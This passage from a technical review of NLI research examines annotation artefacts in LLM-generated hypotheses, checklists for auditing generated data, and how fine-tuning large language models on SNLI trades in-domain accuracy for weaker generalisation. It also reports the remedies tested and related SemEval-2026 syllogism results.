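| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Word-count classifier | BERT | BERT trained on the workers' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7 | 64 | 72 | 72 |
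| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 85 | 91 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 80 | 86 | 65 |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels and the strongest artefacts, so checking the labels alone would not have revealed the artefacts. A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on held-out hypotheses from the workers, which shows that the two sets share many of the same clues.

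The models relied on a few stock phrases. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as heavily. By the paper's counts, roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming", while "sleeping", the workers' favourite, appears in about 3% of the matching part of SNLI. A classifier using only ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

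One cause is that each premise went into a separate prompt, so a model had no access to its earlier outputs, thousands of which already used the swimming pool. Each of these datasets also had a single model as its writer, whereas SNLI had about 2,500 human writers.

Some of the words that give away the label came from the examples in the instructions. In Mistral's data, 99% of the hypotheses containing "there" are entailments, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". "Sitting" and "couch" appear in the sample contradiction, and both are among the words associated with contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses. This resembles the priming that Gururangan and colleagues suspected in human workers. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so there is again no version without the examples for comparison.

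The fuller 2025 version, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, says it is still unclear how much these artefacts harm a model trained on whole pairs. Zhang and Pavlick found little harm from Llama 2's unfiltered pairs, but they had first fine-tuned Llama 2 on MNLI, which may have made its output less repetitive.

The three models date from 2023, but newer ones still produce artefacts when they imitate MNLI. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses about Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. For one set, they used MNLI's instructions and examples; for the other, they told the models to avoid well-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. The gap of almost 24 points is too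 large to put down to chance, even though the sets have only 168 and 148 pairs, but the hypotheses also differ in length.

Models also used these clues when little other information was left. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, eight large language models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. With the text intact, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the pairs that lacked the usual clues, so they could do the inference.

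### Diversity and debiasing are separate aims

Generated data can transfer well and still contain strong artefacts, because the range of subjects in a dataset has little to do with how the wording of its hypotheses predicts the labels. Suppose 80% of the hypotheses in which a generator uses "never" are contradictions, whatever the text is about. After 1,000 occurrences, the word's z-statistic is 31, whether the premises come from one domain or from 38. Z-filtering SNLI removes many artefacts, but the remaining examples are still based on photo captions. A model needs training data on varied subjects to handle a contract, and it also needs less biased data to recognise that a hypothesis containing "never" can be an entailment.

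Liu and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI when the labels were balanced and the training sets were the same size. WANLI's hypotheses are therefore less predictive of the label, but the classifier still scored 8 points above chance. A classifier given only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI, whereas premises can't help predict the label in MNLI because each one appears with all three labels. Some words in WANLI with no obvious connection to a label, such as "second" and "was", also predict one, perhaps because the prompt template given to GPT-3 differed for each label. Training on WANLI still gave the large gains described above, despite these new artefacts.

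For GNLI, Hosseini and colleagues report label accuracy and transfer but no hypothesis-only score, and they did not release the data. GNLI may have inherited artefacts from MNLI. T5-XXL scored 91.8% on MNLI after training on GNLI, almost as high as after training on MNLI itself, so the generated hypotheses must closely resemble those written by MNLI's workers. The better results on TRUE after training on GNLI are evidence that the data is usefully varied, but not that its artefacts are weaker.

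The difficulty of the generated pairs also matters. Models trained on WANLI did better on ANLI than models trained on GNLI at all three model sizes, with less than a sixth as many training pairs, while those trained on GNLI did better on TRUE. When Stacey and colleagues replaced part of a small fine-tuning set with generated pairs, simple pairs helped mainly on easier tests. Pairs written for MNLI's own genres raised accuracy on MNLI no more than pairs from other domains did, so matching the target domain may matter less than expected.

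### Checking generated data

Some artefacts are easiest to prevent in the prompt. The rules for *SEA-NLI*, a test set about Southeast Asian culture, required GPT-5.2 to keep hypotheses for the same premise within four words of each other in length. They also banned contradictions made by simply adding "not", hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and heavy word overlap in entailments. A pilot still contained frequent words tied to particular labels, so the researchers banned those words too.

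They also discarded every pair that either a word-count classifier or an NLI-trained DeBERTa labelled correctly. Only 2.07% of the candidates passed the first round. Native speakers reviewed the pairs and changed 8.9% of the labels. Like AFLite, this kind of classifier filter also removes sound, easy inferences, so it suits a hard test set better than training data.

Before training on generated NLI data, it is worth running these checks:

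1. **Label a random sample without seeing the intended labels, and count errors for each label separately.** GPT-4's contradictions in the SNLI experiment were all correct in the sample, but only 84% of its entailments were.
2. **Train one classifier on the hypotheses alone and another on the premises alone.** Balance the labels, compare with the same amount of human-written data, and keep all pairs with the same premise on one side of the split. Use an encoder as well as a word-count model. A low score is still no guarantee, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out.
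3. **Repeat this for each prompt, editing rule or source.** *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) presents a Hebrew NLI dataset that combines existing hypotheses with rewritten and edited ones. Its makers dropped six editing rules, including verb negation, because a hypothesis-only classifier could recognise the contradictions they produced. In the finished dataset, such a classifier did worse than always choosing the most common label on four of the five sources.
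4. **Count words and short phrases by label.** Look at the share as well as the z-statistic, and compare the worst cases with the wording of the prompt.
5. **Measure the overlap between premise and hypothesis.** In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025), a manual check of 100 generated examples found entailments that nearly repeated the premise and contradictions that relied on a single opposite word. A hypothesis-only test can miss both.
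6. **Remove near-duplicates.** Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compared the generated texts with each other and with the human-written reference data, using a similarity threshold of 0.4. They then used cartography to compare how hard the two kinds of data were to learn. Their tasks did not include NLI, but both steps would carry over.
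7. **Train on equal numbers of generated and human-written pairs, and report shortcut tests and transfer tests separately.** An average over both could hide a dataset that broadens a model's range while strengthening its shortcuts.

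## Fine-tuning large language models without losing generalisation

Large language models can label NLI pairs from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, so they don't need to learn the task from SNLI or MNLI. They still rely on some of the same shortcuts as encoders, and on others learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning two of them on SNLI raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points and lowered it on harder datasets by 5 to 11 points. Replacing a small part of the training data with better-chosen or generated examples recovered some of that loss.

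### What prompted models can already do

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports how several models performed in November 2026 without NLI fine-tuning. All except Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first. The last two columns show how much of its performance each model kept after the researchers deleted every noun.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI, average | Kept on MNLI (%) | Kept on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
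| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, 400 pairs per test) | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each test | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |

The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores are not an upper limit. Even so, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder from 2019, beats most of the prompted models on MNLI.

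Fine-tuning on MNLI probably raises a model's MNLI score partly by teaching it how the annotators settle doubtful cases. *Lost in Inference* examines 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B was marked wrong on and finds that all of them leave some room for interpretation. For one pair, 31 of 100 annotators agreed with the model. Fine-tuning can raise the score on such pairs without making the model any better at inference.

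### Shortcuts that need no fine-tuning

The share of performance kept is

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected by chance. A model that drops from 90% to 70% on a three-label test keeps about 65% of its above-chance performance. Every model that answered directly kept far more on MNLI than on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI and the 32-billion-parameter version 70%.

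Annotation artefacts explain this better than memorised test pairs do. The three language models that retained the most performance on damaged MNLI pairs retained more on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. They retained less on those pairs than on the rest when the researchers removed function words, which include many of the words that give away the label. Grok 4.7 retained about as much performance on ANLI as on MNLI, which may mean that reasoning reduces reliance on artefacts, but this is one model tested on few pairs.

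*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes another shortcut in prompted models, an *attestation bias*, which is a tendency to predict entailment when the model already classifies the hypothesis as true. One test replaces the premise with a random one. A model with this bias might then predict that "Anna visited Oslo" entails "Oslo is the capital of Norway". According to a draft of the same study, *Sources of LLM Hallucination in Natural Language Inference* (2023), GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to predict entailment wrongly when it classified the hypothesis as true, and LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely. Filtering SNLI cannot remove this bias, because it comes from pre-training rather than annotation.

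In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce models' reliance on remembered facts by fine-tuning them on counterfactual pairs, in which the statements are untrue but the inference is valid. An invented example is "Denmark bought Google", which entails "Denmark owns Google". Remembered facts do not help a model judge whether this inference is valid.

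That training data has a shortcut of its own. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that when a pair is an entailment, the verb in the hypothesis tends to be more common in everyday text than the verb in the premise. The difference is small in MNLI and very large in the counterfactual pairs. They fine-tuned four models on those pairs and tested them on a separate two-label dataset, split by whether verb frequency pointed to the right answer. The scores are the chance, in percent, that a model ranks an entailed pair above one that is not entailed:

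| Model | Frequency helps: before | After | Frequency misleads: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement is on pairs where word frequency predicts the correct label. The paper concludes that fine-tuning also weakens inference on pairs where frequency predicts the wrong label, but two of the four models improved slightly on those pairs and only one fell by more than a point. The shortcut is partly legitimate because specific words often entail general ones, as "whisper" entails "talk", and general words tend to be more common. A model that learns the frequency pattern has therefore learned something about entailment, though not enough to handle the exceptions.

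### Better on SNLI, worse on harder sets

Stacey and colleagues measured what fine-tuning costs on a wider range of data. They worked with closed models and limited themselves to 10,000 SNLI pairs. They then tested on eleven datasets or parts of datasets, and called a test "challenging" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The six that qualified were the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI and two less familiar sets:

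- **COPA-NLI**, which they built from an older test of cause and effect. A typical hypothesis states that "It was fragile" is a likelier cause than "It was small" of an item's being packed in bubble wrap. Guessing gives 50%.
- **The implied part of INLI**, where the conclusion follows from what the premise suggests. If whispers follow a woman past her littered lawn, her neighbours dislike the mess.

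| Model | SNLI | ANLI, average | COPA-NLI | INLI, implied | WANLI | Six challenging sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 66.4 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.8 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 65.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 66.1 | 75.8 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
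| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 43.9 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Both language models are old by late 2026, and nobody should assume that the size of the loss carries over to newer ones.

The artefacts in SNLI are only one possible cause of the loss. The prompts contained three examples with written-out reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models learned to give only the label, so some of the drop may come from no longer reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the models apply the labels. About two thirds of Gemini's loss comes from COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI, where a model using SNLI's narrower standard for what a caption entails would reject many correct answers. A test of a particular shortcut, such as HANS, would have helped to separate these causes, but Stacey and colleagues did not include one.

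The amount of SNLI training data had little effect. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7% on the challenging sets after training on 5,000 examples and 59.6% after 20,000, while its SNLI accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.8%. Training on MNLI, which covers five genres, didn't prevent the loss of generalisation either, and the average on the challenging sets was lower, at 56.8%.

### How far encoders are behind

DeBERTa-large was trained on about 55 times as many examples as the large language models, yet scored 11 to 17 points lower on average on the challenging sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. That is reasonable for hard inferences, since DeBERTa scored close to chance on COPA-NLI.

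The comparison is somewhat unfair to encoders, though, because four of the six challenging sets were built against them. ANLI kept hypotheses that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and WANLI was built from pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions wavered. DeBERTa still beat the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on WANLI by a point, and the two scored almost the same on the five easier sets, at 79.5% and 79.6%. An encoder is therefore still a sensible choice for large volumes of simple pairs, especially when it has to run on a laptop.

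### Replacing 15% of the training set

Customers who fine-tune a closed model cannot change the loss function, but they can choose which 10,000 examples to train it on. Stacey and colleagues replaced up to 500 randomly chosen examples for each label.

Their best selection method for the challenging sets was *uncertainty sampling*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini once, ran it on another 10,000 SNLI pairs, and selected those with the highest entropy:

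$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x).$$

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. Entropy serves a similar purpose to variability in dataset cartography, but calculating variability requires predictions from every stage of training, which providers don't reveal.

Entropy does not depend on the dataset's label, so pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label have low entropy and are not selected. This is useful because such pairs are often mislabelled. Selecting the pairs that the model got wrong would include them, and in a sample of 50 pairs chosen that way, 54% had doubtful labels. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4o-mini to rate each pair's difficulty, and joining three hypotheses about the same premise into one. A joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part is a contradiction,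 neutral if no part is a contradiction but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if every part is an entailment.

The model without fine-tuning generated pairs for 51 kinds of text, from legal contracts to remarks overheard in a pub. The simplest pairs had one-sentence premises. A second version had four-sentence premises, and for a third, the model was also told to relate the hypothesis to more than one sentence, for example by contradicting one while mentioning something from another.

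| GPT-4o-mini, with up to 15% replaced by | Six challenging sets | Five easier sets | Doubtful labels in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary SNLI) | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4% |
| Pairs the model got wrong | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Pairs rated difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16% |
| Joined hypotheses | 60.8 | 78.9 | – |
| Most uncertain pairs | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24% |
| Short, simple generated pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 | 4% |
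| Long, simple generated pairs | 58.4 | 82.5 | – |
| Long, complex generated pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 | 12% |

The 1.45-point gain from uncertain pairs was not statistically significant with five seeds. With 20 seeds, the gain was significant but fell to 0.94 points, and about four fifths of that came from COPA-NLI alone. The average gain on ANLI was 0.4 points. Replacing two or three times as many examples brought no further improvement. The method looks better with MNLI as the training data, where the 1.4-point gain came almost entirely from ANLI and the implied part of INLI.

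Short, simple generated pairs raised the average on the easier sets by 3.7 points, and half of that gain came from SciTail, a set of science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on SciTail from 84.6% to 72.6%, and the generated pairs brought it back up to 81.7%. The researchers rated these pairs as easier than SNLI's own, which probably explains why they didn't help on the challenging sets.

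Long, complex pairs helped on both groups of tests. Gemini gained 2.8 points on the challenging sets and 2.2 on the easier ones. Cohere's Command R gained 1.3 points on the easier sets but lost 1.2 on the challenging ones. Unlike the other two models, it trained on pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written. Perhaps a model benefits from its own pairs because they reinforce abilities it had before fine-tuning, but one exception is not enough to establish that.

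Stacey and colleagues checked the generated pairs for difficulty and label errors but not for hypothesis-only accuracy, so they would have missed any new artefacts.

### Keeping a pair only if eight predictions agree

The generator's own labels are unreliable, so the un-fine-tuned model labelled each generated pair eight times from a few-shot prompt. The researchers kept the pair only if all eight labels were the same. If the model independently picks a given label with probability $q$ each time, the pair is kept with that label with probability $q^8$, which is 85% for $q = 0.98$, 43% for $q = 0.9$ and 6% for $q = 0.7$.

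For long, complex pairs, the rule raised the average on the challenging sets from 58.6% to 60.9%, and without it there would have been no gain. Most of the difference came from the implied part of INLI. The rule made little difference for a set of simpler pairs written for MNLI's genres, presumably because the model already labelled them well enough. The rule cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and it discards some pairs only because they are hard.

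### How much of the loss comes back

On the challenging sets, the best remedied models still scored lower than the same models with a prompt, at 61.1% against 64.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 68.7% against 76.9% for Gemini. On the easier sets, the models trained with short, simple pairs scored as well as the prompted models or better, at 83.3% against 83.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 83.6% against 79.2% for Gemini.

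The boundary between the two groups is arbitrary. FEVER-NLI and SciTail, on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2% and 72.6%, only just counted as easier. Averaging all eleven tests avoids the problem:

| Average over eleven tests | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuned on SNLI | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned with long, complex generated pairs | 70.6 | 75.5 |

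Training on the generated pairs reversed a little under half of the loss of generalisation for GPT-4o-mini and about half for Gemini. The prompted GPT-4o-mini result comes from a single run, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of several points over eleven tests.

Contamination could exaggerate the loss if the models had memorised test pairs in pre-training and fine-tuning made them harder to recall. Stacey and colleagues could not rule this out for closed models. It is a weak explanation for Gemini's largest losses, which were on COPA-NLI and INLI, because the researchers built COPA-NLI themselves, though from older questions, and INLI dates from 2025. For open models, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* compared pairs whose premises appear in OLMo's pre-training data with pairs whose premises do not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference in how well models handled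 damaged text, and those differences were not all in the same direction.

### When fine-tuning is still worth doing

Fine-tuning is worthwhile when the pairs to be judged closely resemble the training data and the user wants them labelled in the same way. In one run, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples cost about $5 and raised its SNLI score by 7.5 points. Adding the 593,000 generated pairs in Z-Aug would have raised the cost to about $300. For varied or difficult text, prompting the model without fine-tuning is the better default. Anyone who does fine-tune should compare the result with the prompted model on data from other sources, because a model fine-tuned with a method meant to preserve generalisation can beat one fine-tuned on ordinary data and still do worse than the prompted model.

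It can also pay when the task is narrow and rules can produce any number of correct examples. A 2026 shared task, SemEval-2026 Task 11, asked systems whether syllogisms were valid regardless of whether their conclusions were believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, although the conclusion is true. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) calls the influence of believability the content effect, which is a close relative of attestation bias. The task's score, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, penalises even a small effect heavily:

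$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}.$$

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a small multilingual DeBERTa, fine-tuned on rule-generated syllogisms, reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on three of the four subtasks. The UFAL-CUNI system, which used 4-billion-parameter reasoning models to translate the sentences into logic for a theorem prover, reached about 95% on most subtasks. Syllogisms suit fine-tuning unusually well because there are only 256 forms, and a generator can cover and label them all without an annotator or a language model. On the remaining subtask, which added irrelevant premises in 12 languages, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 89.1%, and a content effect of just 2.89 points reduced its score to 37.8.
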